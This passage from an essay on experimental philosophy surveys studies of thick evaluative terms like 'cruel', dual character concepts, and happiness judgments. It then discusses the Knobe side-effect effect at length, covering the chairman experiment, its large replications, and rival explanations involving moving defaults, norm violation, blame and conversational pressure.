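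### Experiments on taking the evaluation back

Linguists test whether a sentence means something or only suggests it by checking whether the speaker can take it back without contradicting himself. "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that she left a few, but the speaker can add that he isn't saying she did. If he calls something a couch, though, he can't add that he isn't saying it is furniture. Willemsen and Reuter (2021) applied this test to thick terms in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*. They taught online participants what a contradiction is, excluded those who failed both test questions, and analyzed the answers of the remaining 779. Each participant read several sentences of one type and rated from 1 to 9 whether the speaker contradicted herself.

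| What the speaker takes back | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A hint that depends on context | The chocolate is good value, but I'm not saying we should buy it | 2.70 |
| A hint that the words usually carry | Zoe ate some of the cookies, but I'm not saying she left any | 3.04 |
| The praise in a positive thick term | Amy's behavior was friendly, but I'm not saying anything positive about it | 5.98 |
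| The criticism in a negative thick term | Amy's behavior was rude, but I'm not saying anything negative about it | 7.29 |
| Part of the meaning | This is a couch, but I'm not saying it is furniture | 7.33 |

Calling a person's behavior cruel and then taking back the criticism scored 8.05, the highest of the twelve thick terms and about the same as the couch example. "Honest" scored lowest, at 5.12. When the sentences described Amy's character instead of her behavior, negative terms averaged 7.21 and positive terms 6.22.

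These results are strong evidence against the idea that "cruel" only suggests condemnation, as "some" suggests "not all". They are weaker evidence that the condemnation is part of the word's meaning, because Väyrynen's account also predicts that a flat retraction will sound bad, since it clashes with an assumption that every listener makes. His evidence comes from gentler sentences, such as "Whether or not this is a good thing, Isolde is chaste", which the experiment did not include. Willemsen and Reuter also left out terms tied to religion or sexual morality because many people object to those terms. They acknowledge that their results do not refute every pragmatic account.

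Willemsen and Reuter had expected higher contradiction ratings for negative terms than for positive ones, although no philosophical account of thick concepts had predicted a difference. One possible explanation is that people can easily imagine someone being too honest but not someone being cruel to just the right degree. But the difference also appeared in sentences about character, and it is harder to think of cases in which honesty is a bad trait. Another possible explanation is that criticism damages reputations, so people are less willing to let a speaker withdraw it. If so, the high rating for "cruel" partly reflects disapproval of the speaker, and moral judgment influenced the participants' judgments about contradiction.

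Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, then found the same difference between "good" and "bad", which makes the test harder to interpret. Most philosophers accept that being positive is part of what "good" means. So if people are fairly tolerant of a speaker who says "good" and takes back the praise, their similar tolerance with "friendly" doesn't show that the praise lies outside that word's meaning.

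Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, offer an explanation that covers both kinds of word. They asked 700 people whether a speaker who uses an evaluative term and then insists that it was meant in a fully neutral way is contradicting themselves. For negative terms, participants mostly said yes. For positive thick terms, the average rating was 4.90, near the middle of the 1-to-9 scale, but most answers clustered at the ends, with 1 and 9 the most common. Willemsen and colleagues conclude that positive terms have two uses, one that praises and one that reports only that somebody met the ordinary standard of decency. A customer who calls a cashier honest for giving the right change may be using the word in the second way.

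Two further experiments support this. In one, 340 people rated how far an act departed from what they expect of others, and negative acts departed by an average of 1.66 points, against 0.91 for positive ones. The other compared behavior that met expectations with behavior that exceeded them. When the behavior only met expectations, participants thought a speaker who used a positive term was giving little or no praise. "Cruel" has no everyday use for behavior that only meets expectations, because nobody expects a minimum amount of cruelty from others. Calling an act cruel may therefore be more closely tied to a person's moral views than calling it honest.

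### Scientists, happiness and well-being

Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, found that in large collections of text, "truly" and "really" often bring out the evaluative side of an adjective, as in "truly courageous". Some nouns work similarly. A woman who runs experiments all day but fudges any result she dislikes is a scientist by occupation, but people may also say she is not a true scientist. Knobe, Prasada and Newman (2013), in *Dual character concepts and the normative dimension of conceptual representation*, tested the concept of a scientist and six others, including art, mother and criminal. They found that when something had a category's usual concrete features but did not serve the value associated with it, people said it belonged to the category in one sense but not in another.

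Concepts such as *scientist* are called *dual character concepts*. In a thick concept such as cruelty, description and evaluation apply together, whereas in a dual character concept either can be enough for the concept to apply. An amateur who cares only about finding the truth may be a true scientist without a job in science or a laboratory. The value need not be moral. *Jack is a True Scientist* explains it as a commitment to fulfilling an ideal function, and a scientist could have that commitment while treating her family badly.

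Such concepts may not form a distinct class. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) ran three studies and concluded that much more general features of language probably explain the same patterns. Keiser argues in *Dual Character Concept Terms* that words like "scientist" have two related meanings, which French and Spanish distinguish. If either explanation is right, a dispute over whether the woman who fudges results is a scientist may disappear once the speakers say which sense they mean.

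Happiness is closer to the chairman's case, because "happy", like "intentionally", seems to describe only a person's mind. Sven Nyholm told participants about a man who often found his work upsetting but felt deeply fulfilled by the thought that he was contributing to an important cause. All participants received the same description of the man's mind, but the moral quality of what he did varied. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* reports that people said he was happy when he was doing good but not when he was doing harm.

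Participants might have doubted that a man who did harm really felt fulfilled, in which case their moral judgment would have served as evidence about how he felt. *True happiness* tested this and found that changes in how people saw his psychological state could not explain the effect. Another study in the paper found that moral value affected judgments of happiness in a way that other kinds of value did not. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao (2014), in *The Good in Happiness*, propose that being happy, in the ordinary sense, means having positive states of mind that are good to have.

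People might also withhold the word "happy" from a wrongdoer because they dislike him. But the same dislike should make them quicker to call bad people unhappy, and an experiment by Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe seems to show that moral judgment has no such effect on "unhappy". In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, they conclude that some emotion concepts only pick out a psychological state, while others also involve moral evaluation. The difference between "happy" and "unhappy" is some evidence that moral judgment's influence on "happy" is constitutive, although an unwillingness to say anything nice about a wrongdoer could also produce it.

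Psychologists who study happiness usually define it by pleasant feelings and satisfaction with life, and leave morality out. This is legitimate if they say so, but readers may take their results to be about happiness in the ordinary sense. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has examined the same problem in research on well-being. She calls a hypothesis a *mixed claim* if it states an empirical relationship but defines at least one of its variables using a value judgment. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example, because researchers have to decide what makes a life go well before they can measure the effect of commuting on it.

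That decision can alter the result. Hooker (2022) calls a concept of well-being moralized if some of what constitutes well-being depends on moral distinctions, as it does for people who think sadistic pleasures add nothing to the sadist's well-being. Suppose a survey finds that prison guards who bully inmates enjoy their work more than those who don't. On that moralized definition, the extra enjoyment does not count toward the bullies' well-being, although their survey answers are the same. Moral views may properly shape the choice of definition, but a researcher who then lowers the bullies' reported enjoyment out of disgust has falsified the data.

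### Changing the verdict "that was cruel"

Suppose an angler leaves a fish to suffocate on a dock while he finishes his sandwich. Mia and Leo both see it, and they agree that the fish is in pain and that the angler knows and does not care. Mia believes that animal pain matters morally, and Leo does not. She calls the act cruel, and he disagrees.

If "cruel" were a fixed description with a verdict attached, such as "causes pain with indifference, and is bad for it", Mia and Leo would have to agree that the description fits. Leo could refuse to condemn the angler, but his moral view would give him no grounds for denying that the description applies to the act. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, his moral view does give him grounds, because the act is cruel only if the fish's pain is an evil, and he and Mia disagree about that. If Leo came to share Mia's view of animals, he should change his verdict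 on whether the act is cruel, although he would have learned nothing new about what happened on the dock.

If McDowell and Williams are right that description and evaluation are inseparable, no formula could list all the ways moral views can affect the verdict. Leo would have to understand what people who condemn cruelty see in it, and he might then recognize cruelty in acts unlike any earlier example. This makes it harder to show that a particular moral consideration was irrelevant, but it doesn't make every one relevant.

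On Väyrynen's account, the angler's act can be cruel whether or not it was bad, so disapproving of the act as a whole cannot make "cruel" true of it. Leo might say, "Whether or not there was anything wrong with it, it was cruel." But Väyrynen allows that a thick term's meaning may include an embedded evaluation, as long as it excludes the overall verdict. If the meaning of "cruel" includes such an evaluation, whether the act was cruel still depends partly on whether a fish's pain is an evil.

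None of these accounts allows Mia to call the act cruel because she has learned that the angler cheats on his taxes. Her anger also cannot justify a higher estimate of how long the fish took to die or how much the angler noticed. The verdict of cruelty depends on these descriptive judgments, so she needs to make them before she can know whether there was any cruelty to be angry about.

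## The side-effect effect: what the experiments found

In the chairman experiment and others like it, people's answers about whether someone caused an outcome intentionally have shifted with how good or bad the outcome was. Whether the angler made the fish suffer intentionally seems to be a question about his mind that Mia could settle before blaming him, but her answer may also depend on how bad she thinks the suffering is.

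The experiments mostly concern *side effects*, outcomes that a person foresees but is not trying to bring about. Philosophers disagreed about whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally. Alfred Mele held in 2001 that they never do, while Michael Bratman thought that they sometimes do. Ordinary speakers seemed to agree with Mele, since Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had concluded in 1997 that people call an outcome intentional only if the person was trying to produce it. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), Knobe decided that this conclusion was too hasty and tested whether people's answers depend on what the side effect is.

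### The chairman and the lieutenant

Knobe approached 78 people in a public park in Manhattan and gave each one of two stories at random. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the harm and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, which harms the environment as predicted. The help version is almost word for word the same, except that the program helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

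Eighty-two percent of those who read the harm version said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 percent of those who read the help version said he helped it intentionally. Researchers call this difference the *side-effect effect*, or the Knobe effect.

To check that the result did not depend on the story being about companies and pollution, Knobe gave 42 other people a military story. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and says he cares only about taking the hill, not about what happens to the soldiers. In one version, the move puts the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire and saves them. Seventy-seven percent said the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in danger, and 30 percent said he intentionally took them out of it.

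Participants also rated from 0 to 6 how much blame or praise the man deserved. Across the two experiments, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 and praise for the help averaged 1.4. People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise might explain the difference in judgments of intention. The correlation only weakly supports this, because it combines the harm and help versions. Anything about the harm versions that led people both to assign more blame and to call the side effect intentional more often would produce the correlation, even if neither judgment affected the other.

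Knobe did not claim to have settled the philosophers' dispute, since people may be wrong to call side effects intentional. But Mele withdrew his view in response to an earlier version of Knobe's paper.

### Repeating the experiment

Knobe tested 78 people in one park, which is a small basis for a claim about how people think. He later reported that the effect also appears among Hindi speakers, who read the stories in translation, and among four-year-olds, who heard a simplified version.

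The largest test of the effect was part of *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 published findings with samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the findings failed to replicate, but the chairman result held up better than almost any other. The 7,982 participants in the chairman study rated how intentionally he acted on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.34 for harming and 2.17 for helping. Dividing the difference between the two averages by the typical spread of individual answers gives an effect size, *Cohen's d*, of 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original experiment. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The effect was statistically significant in 95 percent of the individual samples.

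The same project failed to confirm a finding that built on Knobe's. In a study of 44 people, participants thought that a director who encouraged gay couples to kiss acted more intentionally than one who encouraged couples in general, and the link between disgust and judgments of intention was stronger in the gay-kissing version. The original researchers took this as a sign of disapproval that people might not express openly. Among 7,117 new participants, the two average ratings were nearly identical, 3.48 and 3.51, and disgust made very little difference to either. This is a reason to doubt that judgments of intention reveal hidden moral attitudes. It does not count against the chairman result, where the difference in moral value is obvious.

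A second replication project, by Florian Cova and colleagues, focused on experimental philosophy, which studies philosophical questions by surveying people's judgments. The project repeated the 2003 study, and FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that replication as successful.

Most of these researchers used whatever participants they could easily recruit. The Hindi speakers, for example, belonged to South Asian student clubs at Princeton and Yale, so their answers are better evidence about translation than about life in India. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, avoided this problem by giving a slightly shortened version of the stories to a random sample of the German population. Among their 2,295 respondents, 90.5 percent of those who read the harm version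 said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5 percent of those who read the help version. This gap is wider than in nearly every earlier study, though differences in language and wording make close comparisons unreliable.

In the German data, people who read the harm version and called the harm intentional gave an average blame rating of 5.3 out of 6, while those who did not call it intentional gave 3.7. Praise ratings differed similarly in the help version, so the connection between these ratings and judgments of intention does not come only from combining the two stories. Either judgment could influence the other, since people ordinarily blame someone more for what they think he did on purpose.

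All these studies use invented stories, so repeating them more carefully cannot show what people say about real events. McGuire (2014) argues that the effect may be an artifact of this method, and that people may use "intentionally" this way only when considering hypothetical cases.

### People who answer differently

In the German sample, 90.5 percent of those who read about the harm called it intentional, compared with 7.5 percent of those who read about the help. Each person read only one story, so we can't tell who would have answered both the same way. But random assignment made the two groups alike apart from chance, so the difference between the two figures implies that at least 83 percent of people like these would call the harm intentional and the help unintentional if they read each story on its own.

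Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski (2007) gave both stories to the same people and found that many answered both in the same way. They proposed that people interpret "intentionally" differently, with some taking it to mean that the chairman knew what would happen, which is true in both stories, and others that he was aiming at it, which is true in neither. The lower rate of asymmetric answers may also have a simpler cause, since people who see the two stories side by side may feel pressure to be consistent.

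Schmidt-Petri and colleagues looked for characteristics that go with a stronger or weaker effect. They estimated how much each characteristic changed the gap between the harm and help answers, allowing for the others:

- For people in managerial positions, the gap was about 11 percentage points wider.
- For first-generation immigrants it was about 20 points narrower, but second-generation immigrants did not differ reliably from natives.
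- For women it was about 5 points wider, a difference small enough that it could be chance.
- Religious affiliation and having young children both went with a narrower gap, by about 7 and 13 points.

Personality made no detectable difference. The managers blamed and praised the chairman about as much as everyone else did, so stronger blame does not easily explain why their answers about intention were more sharply divided.

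These differences add up for some groups. The model predicts that 97 percent of native German women who are managers without a religious affiliation would call the harm intentional, and that 1 percent would call the help intentional. For first-generation immigrant men with a religious affiliation and young children, the predictions are 71 and 43 percent. Few respondents belonged to groups this specific, and Schmidt-Petri and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so they present the associations as hypotheses for later studies. Across the whole sample, almost all the variation the model explains comes from which story a person read.

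The variation in people's answers does not establish Schmidt-Petri and colleagues' conclusion that there is almost certainly no single true explanation of what is going on in people's minds. People could all reach their answers by the same process and still differ because they disagree about how bad the harm is or understand the German word *absichtlich* a little differently. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues themselves mention differing moral norms and language skills as possible reasons for the immigrants' answers.

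### Deciding, desiring and knowing

Pettit and Knobe (2009), in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, collected earlier results and ran new experiments to see whether the effect extends beyond "intentionally" to other words for a person's attitude. If it didn't, it might be only a quirk of vocabulary. They used the chairman story for their new question about deciding. For "advocated" and "in favor of", they wrote a story about an assistant manager who argues for a new way of serving coffee because it will raise profits. The change will also give the employees more work in one version and less in the other, and the assistant manager dismisses this in both. The table shows the results.

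| Statement | Measure | Bad side effect | Good side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the chairman's intention to bring it about | Share agreeing | 29% | 0% |
| The chairman had a desire to bring it about | Average, 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| The chairman decided to bring it about | Average, 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| The assistant manager advocated it | Average, 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| The assistant manager was in favor of it | Average, 1 to 7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

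The average of 3.4 is below the middle of the scale, so on the whole people did not think the chairman had a desire to harm the environment. But they rejected that idea less firmly than they rejected a desire to help. Pettit and Knobe argue that this gap is what matters, and that "intentionally" attracted attention only because its two averages fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. Their own experiments were small, with 37 and 62 students, but there is broader support for the verb "intend". Fiery Cushman wrote 21 pairs of stories about side effects, and in every pair people agreed more that the agent intended the bad effect than the good one.

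However, the share of people who say the chairman meant to do harm depends on how the question is worded. In a study by Hugh McCann, 64 percent of participants said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, 42 percent that he intended to harm it, and 27 percent that harming it was his intention.

Knowledge is a more surprising case, because a person can know that something will happen without being for or against it. James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter (2010) used the chairman stories but asked whether the chairman *knew* that the program would harm or help the environment. The vice-president tells him so in both versions, yet people were more inclined to say that he knew about the harm than about the benefit.

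*Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* (Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues, 2022) combined 98 comparisons of this kind, with 12,568 respondents. The average effect was 0.64 on Cohen's scale, less than half the size of the original effect for "intentionally". Small studies with large effects may have inflated this figure, and a correction for studies that might be missing reduced it to 0.52. The effect fell to 0.31 when the question was about what a third party knew, rather than what the person who acted knew. It was also smaller for non-moral norms. Stories that made the side effect unlikely produced about the same effect as the others, which counts against the idea that people simply expect bad outcomes to be more probable.

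### When the side effect is not morally bad

The simplest description of all these results is that people attribute more to someone's mind when they think the side effect is morally bad. As direct support, Knobe cites the finding that people who start out with different moral views about harming the environment also disagree about whether the chairman harmed it intentionally. But the effect persists in some cases where the side effect is morally good or neutral, so this description is incomplete.

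In 2007, Knobe tested a morally good side effect with a story set in Nazi Germany, where a law requires companies to help identify people to be sent to concentration camps. The head of a company makes organizational changes purely to increase profits. He knows that the changes will violate the law in one version and fulfill it in the other, and he doesn't care either way. Although violating this law is the better thing to do, people were more willing to say that he violated it intentionally than that he fulfilled it intentionally. Moral disapproval of the act cannot explain this, unless people were reacting to lawbreaking before they considered the law's purpose.

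The question in this experiment was about the requirements of the law, which may direct attention to the legal norm and away from the moral one. An experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer suggests that such wording affects people's answers. He gave two groups the same story, in which a man throws a die and gets a six, which detonates a bomb that kills someone called Smith. When Nadelhoffer asked one group whether the man killed Smith intentionally, 87.5 percent said yes, but only 55 percent of the other group said that he threw the six intentionally. As Maćkiewicz and colleagues point out, there is a norm against killing but no general norm against throwing sixes.

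Edouard Machery (2008) tested a case in which no norm is broken. A thirsty man named Joe goes to buy the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version, the cashier tells him that it comes in a free commemorative cup, and in the other that the price has gone up by a dollar. Joe says he doesn't care and just wants the biggest drink. People were much more willing to say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally than that he got the cup intentionally, although there is nothing wrong with paying a dollar more for a drink. The comparison with the chairman is imperfect, because Joe has to pay the dollar to get his smoothie, whereas harming the environment did not help the chairman make money.

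Researchers have also found the effect with aesthetic and conventional norms. In 2009, Pettit and Knobe wrote that nobody still thought the trigger was just a judgment that the side effect was morally good or bad. Moral badness is often enough to produce the effect, but a broken law or an unwelcome cost can apparently produce it too.

Participants were randomly assigned to read one story or the other, so the change from help to harm must have caused the difference in their answers about the chairman. But the percentages alone don't show which of the rival explanations of that difference is correct. We also can't count the mistaken answers by checking them against what the chairman really intended, because he is fictional and the story contains no further facts about his mind.

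## Why the side-effect effect occurs, and whether it is a mistake

People call the chairman's harm intentional but not his help, and whether this is a mistake depends on how they reach the two answers. Moral considerations may be part of the concept of intentional action, the harm may be evidence about his mind, or people may blame him first and look for grounds afterward. They might also doubt that he harmed the environment intentionally, but say that he did because denying it would sound like an excuse. Researchers have defended each of these explanations, and several others in which moral judgment plays little or no part.

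### A standard that moves

Knobe thinks moral considerations belong to people's *competence* with the concept of intentional action, meaning the understanding that guides them when they apply it correctly. On the rival view, the competence is entirely non-moral and something such as anger interferes with it. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe works out his proposal for the phrase "in favor of":

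1. People place the agent's attitude toward an outcome on a scale that runs from strongly against to strongly for.
2. They treat one point on the scale as the default, which is the attitude they would expect someone to have toward an outcome of that kind.
3. They say the agent was in favor of the outcome if his attitude is far enough past the default, in the direction of "for".
4. Their moral views help to set the default. It is slightly "for" when the outcome is helping the environment, and slightly "against" when it is harming the environment.

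The chairman is indifferent in both stories, so his attitude is at the same point on the scale. That point is below the default for helping but above the default for harming. Knobe compares this to a teacher who gives an A to any score at least 20 points above a default, which is 75 for an easy test and 65 for a harder one. The same score of 90 gets an A only on the harder test.

Cova describes in *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument* how the account extends to "intentionally". On this view, an agent brings about a side effect intentionally only if he wants it at least as much as people expect him to. The moral judgment involved is about harming the environment in general, so a person could make it before hearing anything about the chairman, whereas blame has to be for something he did.

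Knobe's account correctly predicts how people judge an agent who regrets a bad side effect. Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian wrote a story about a city planner who cleans up pollution, knowing that the plan will put people out of work, and who feels awful about it. Participants thought the job losses were bad but did not say that he caused them intentionally. On Knobe's account, this is because the planner's regret is close to the default attitude toward causing job losses. The result is evidence against the view that people call every foreseen bad side effect intentional.

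A second piece of evidence comes from Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle, who tried to make the chairman's desire equally strong in both stories. They wrote a help story in which he is delighted to help the environment. Participants rated his desire to help at 3.67 on average, close to the 3.55 for his desire to harm in the original story. If people's answers depended only on how much he wanted the outcome, they should have been similar for the two stories. But 87 percent said that he harmed the environment intentionally, and only 56 percent that he helped it intentionally. Cova reports that later studies found the same remaining gap, and that participants' moral expectations statistically accounted for the effect of switching between the stories. This supports a moving default fairly directly, because those studies measured the expectations instead of assuming them.

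Frank Hindriks objects that to act intentionally is to act in a certain frame of mind. If the chairman's mind is the same in both stories, an observer's opinion about the environment should make no difference. Cova thinks this explains why the effect surprises even people who share the intuitions behind it. Hindriks appeals instead to the chairman's own opinion, arguing that the chairman harms the environment intentionally because he recognizes that the harm is a reason not to start the program and goes ahead without caring. Cova tested this proposal in two studies and concluded that it should be rejected, although he thinks some of the idea behind it can be saved.

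The objection is weaker than it looks, because many ordinary descriptions compare a fact with a separate standard. A person who turns up at ten past eight is late for an eight o'clock train but early for most parties that start at eight. On Knobe's account, "intentionally" still describes the chairman's attitude, but relative to the attitude people expect. *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, by Mikayla Kelley, suggests why the concept might work this way. Kelley argues that its role is to focus evaluative concern on some of the things people do and not others. If so, it would be odd if the badness of what someone does had no bearing on whether the concept applies.

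If Knobe is right, the influence is constitutive and people's answers are proper. Two observers who agree about everything in the chairman's mind could still disagree about whether he acted intentionally, because they disagree about whether damaging the environment is wrong. Mia and Leo could disagree in the same way about whether the angler was cruel. But Joe's smoothie shows that a default would sometimes have to come from what people ordinarily want, since paying an extra dollar is not a moral matter. Knobe accepts that the agent's own interests can affect people's answers, and that his account still needs a general theory of how people choose the alternatives they compare with what happened. Without one, it is too easy to pick a default that fits each new result.

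### What breaking a norm reveals

On Uttich and Lombrozo's explanation, "intentionally" can have a purely descriptive meaning. People start with expectations about what a chairman is like, then revise them when they see what he does. They learn more about him if he goes ahead with a harmful program than if he goes ahead with a helpful one, just as they learn more about someone who wears a gown in a café than about someone who wears one at commencement.

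The size of such an inference can be worked out with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a credence of 0.3 that a chairman is indifferent to the environment, and 0.7 that he is concerned about it. An indifferent chairman would go ahead with a profitable, harmful program with probability 0.95, and a concerned one with probability 0.2. When the observer learns that he went ahead, the credence that he is indifferent should become

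(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.285 / 0.425 ≈ 0.67.

If the program helps the environment, both kinds of chairman would go ahead with probability 0.95, so the credence stays at 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.665) = 0.30. The observer has applied the same rule to both cases and reached very different views of the two men. These numbers are only an illustration, but the observer's views would differ in the same direction whenever concern for the environment would deter someone from the harmful program but not the helpful one.

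Uttich and Lombrozo tested the idea by changing the norm while keeping the harm the same. In one of their stories, the chairman learns that a program has a 25 percent chance of harming the environment. An unenforced industry standard permits such programs only if the chance of harm is under 5 percent in one version, and under 45 percent in the other. He says he doesn't care about the environment, the program goes ahead, and the harm occurs. The action, risk and outcome are the same in both versions, but he violates the standard only in the first.

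Three hundred students each read one of twelve stories. Some were about a doctor or a trucking company, and half involved a convention instead of a moral norm, such as whether a product called a Gizmo should be darker or lighter than blue. Overall, participants found it more appropriate to say that the agent acted intentionally when he broke the norm than when he met it, and the effect did not differ reliably between moral norms and conventions. The moral version of the chairman story showed no reliable effect on its own, so Uttich and Lombrozo repeated it with 431 people. The average rating, from 1 to 7, was 4.96 when the chairman broke the norm and 4.42 when he met it.

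That difference is real but small. In another of their samples, Knobe's original stories produced averages of 5.3 for harming and 1.4 for helping, a gap about seven times as wide. Uttich and Lombrozo answer that participants would have applied a general norm against harming the environment in both versions, so the chairman who met the industry standard was still breaking a norm. This is plausible, but it means the experiment can't show how much of the original effect comes from norms.

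The standard might also have affected participants' answers by teaching them how bad a 25 percent risk is. To rule this out, Uttich and Lombrozo used outcomes that people already had opinions about. They asked 96 students to imagine being the assistant of a superhero or a supervillain who is deciding whom to promote. In one story, a henchman robs a bank with a nerve agent. As a side effect, the townspeople become much sicker or much healthier, and he doesn't care which. When the henchman worked for the superhero, participants gave higher ratings of intention for harm than for help. When he worked for the supervillain, for whom doing good breaks the rules, they gave slightly higher ratings for help than for harm. The participants themselves still thought the harm was bad and the help was good.

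This is good evidence that people can apply a norm they don't accept. But participants answered as the supervillain's assistant, and in that role they also changed their judgments about how much praise or blame Bob deserved. Someone who thinks that blame or a moving default explains the effect could say that participants took on the villain's values. Only eight people read each version, so the details are also uncertain.

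In the third experiment, participants who had read that the chairman harmed the environment thought him more likely to harm it again the next month, and to violate ethical standards, than did participants who had read that he helped it. Both groups expected worse of him than did people who knew only that he was a chairman. For a similar story about a doctor, the differences were in the expected direction but not statistically reliable. Uttich and Lombrozo acknowledge that other accounts could fit these results, such as one in which blame affects everything people think about the agent.

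### The chairman has already said that he doesn't care

In Knobe's stories, the chairman announces that he is indifferent, so people don't have to infer it from his decision. Suppose his announcement raises the observer's credence that he is indifferent from 0.3 to 0.95 before the program starts. Updating on his decision by Bayes' theorem then raises that credence to about 0.99 in the harm case and leaves it at 0.95 in the help case. The gap between the cases shrinks from 0.37 to 0.04, and a gap of 0.04 is far too small to explain why most people answer yes to one question and no to the other.

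Uttich and Lombrozo reply that a chairman who accepts harm to the environment for the sake of profit reveals more than indifference, because he shows that he values profit above the environment. If his program happens to help the environment, he never has to choose between the two, so his ranking of them remains unclear. People may treat ranking the environment below profit as enough like a desire or an intention to count the harm as intentional, even if they don't think he wanted it.

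However, someone who doesn't care *at all* about the environment obviously values profit more, so participants who believe the chairman already know his ranking in both stories. The reply therefore works only if participants partly discount what he says. Uttich and Lombrozo assume the opposite about the city planner. His decision also reveals a ranking, with clean air above jobs, but Uttich and Lombrozo say people believe him when he says he feels awful, and so don't need to infer anything more. They would need to explain why people believe the planner and not the chairman.

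One possible explanation is that people sometimes sound tougher in meetings than they are. A chairman who dismisses the environment when nothing is at stake might still hesitate if a program would damage it. The chairman in the harm story removes that doubt by going ahead. In the third experiment, participants expected worse behavior from him than from the chairman in the help story, who had been just as dismissive, which suggests that people do infer something like this.

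This kind of inference is legitimate evidential influence, as long as it is no stronger than the evidence justifies. But it probably explains only part of the effect. Guglielmo and Malle's participants attributed about the same desire to the chairman in both stories, yet a gap of 31 percentage points remained.

### Blame first

Alicke and Nadelhoffer argue that readers of the harm story condemn the chairman at once. People are supposed to establish whether someone meant to do harm before they blame him, but these readers blame the chairman first and then want to justify it. Because people usually deserve more blame for what they do intentionally, the readers interpret his indifference as intention. The help story gives them no similar motive. Knobe compares people who reason like this to prosecutors who examine the evidence with a conviction in mind.

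This would be a distorting influence. Wanting to blame the chairman is no reason to think that he acted intentionally, and a judgment of intention that depended on the blame could not also support it.

Alicke and Nadelhoffer's best evidence is that people reason in this way about many other things, as a large body of research on motivated reasoning shows. The evidence about the chairman himself is less favorable. Knobe describes several attempts to test the account:

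- Liane Young and colleagues gave the stories to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have very weak emotional reactions. They showed the usual pattern, and every one of them said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.
- Guglielmo and Malle compared statistical models of how participants' answers were related. The models in which judgments of intention influenced blame fitted better than those in which blame influenced judgments of intention.
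- They also timed people's answers, and found that people generally judged whether an act was intentional before they judged whether to blame the agent.
- Keys and Pizarro described the chairman as a nice or a nasty person. This changed how much participants blamed him but had no significant overall effect on whether they said he acted intentionally.

None of these studies is decisive. Alicke replies to the first that a person could want to justify blame without feeling any emotion. The reaction times might reflect how long people take to reach a considered verdict of blame, which could come after a quick sense that the chairman is in the wrong. Statistical models of answers collected at about the same time are weak evidence about which came first. The experiment on the chairman's character is harder to dismiss, because Keys and Pizarro assigned the descriptions at random and changed how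 much people blamed him. If blame were the main cause of the effect, people's judgments of intention should have changed too.

The cases of the regretful city planner and Joe's smoothie also limit what blame can explain, although a defender of the blame account could say that a different process produces the same pattern in Joe's case. Blame may still influence some people, or most people in cases that make them angrier than a short story about a company's profits does.

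### What a denial would suggest

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued in 2004 that the effect might reflect what people want their answer to imply in conversation, rather than a belief that the chairman acted intentionally. "He didn't do it intentionally" is a common excuse. A participant who thinks the chairman deserves blame, and has only one question to answer, may therefore say he did it intentionally so as not to seem to excuse him. Nobody would take "he didn't help intentionally" as an excuse, so the help story creates no such pressure.

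Knobe illustrates the idea with a building whose only bathroom has been boarded up for three years. If a questionnaire asks whether the building has a bathroom, the owner may tick "no" because the person asking presumably wants one that works, even though the owner knows the room is still a bathroom. Similarly, if Adams and Steadman are right, participants have not misjudged the chairman's mind but have given cooperative answers that are literally false. Researchers would then be mistaken to treat those answers as a guide to the concept of intentional action.

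If this is what happens, people should stop calling the harm intentional once they have another way to condemn the chairman. Nichols and Ulatowski expected this, and let participants choose between saying that he harmed the environment intentionally and is responsible, and saying that he did not do it intentionally *but* is responsible. People were as likely to choose "intentionally" as before. Tiziana Zalla and colleagues found the usual pattern among people with Asperger's syndrome, who tend to answer questions literally. Knobe adds that people are more willing to say that the chairman harmed the environment "in order to" increase profits (an average of 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7) than that he helped it in order to do so (3.0). It is hard to see how denying that he harmed the environment in order to increase profits would excuse him.

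Lindauer and Southwood (2021), in *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, suspected that earlier researchers had not let people condemn the chairman strongly enough. They asked participants how much they agreed that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, is morally responsible, and should be blamed. Participants tended to agree, about as much as another group agreed that the chairman in the help story did not help intentionally. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that the effect disappeared once people no longer needed the word "intentionally" to express blame.

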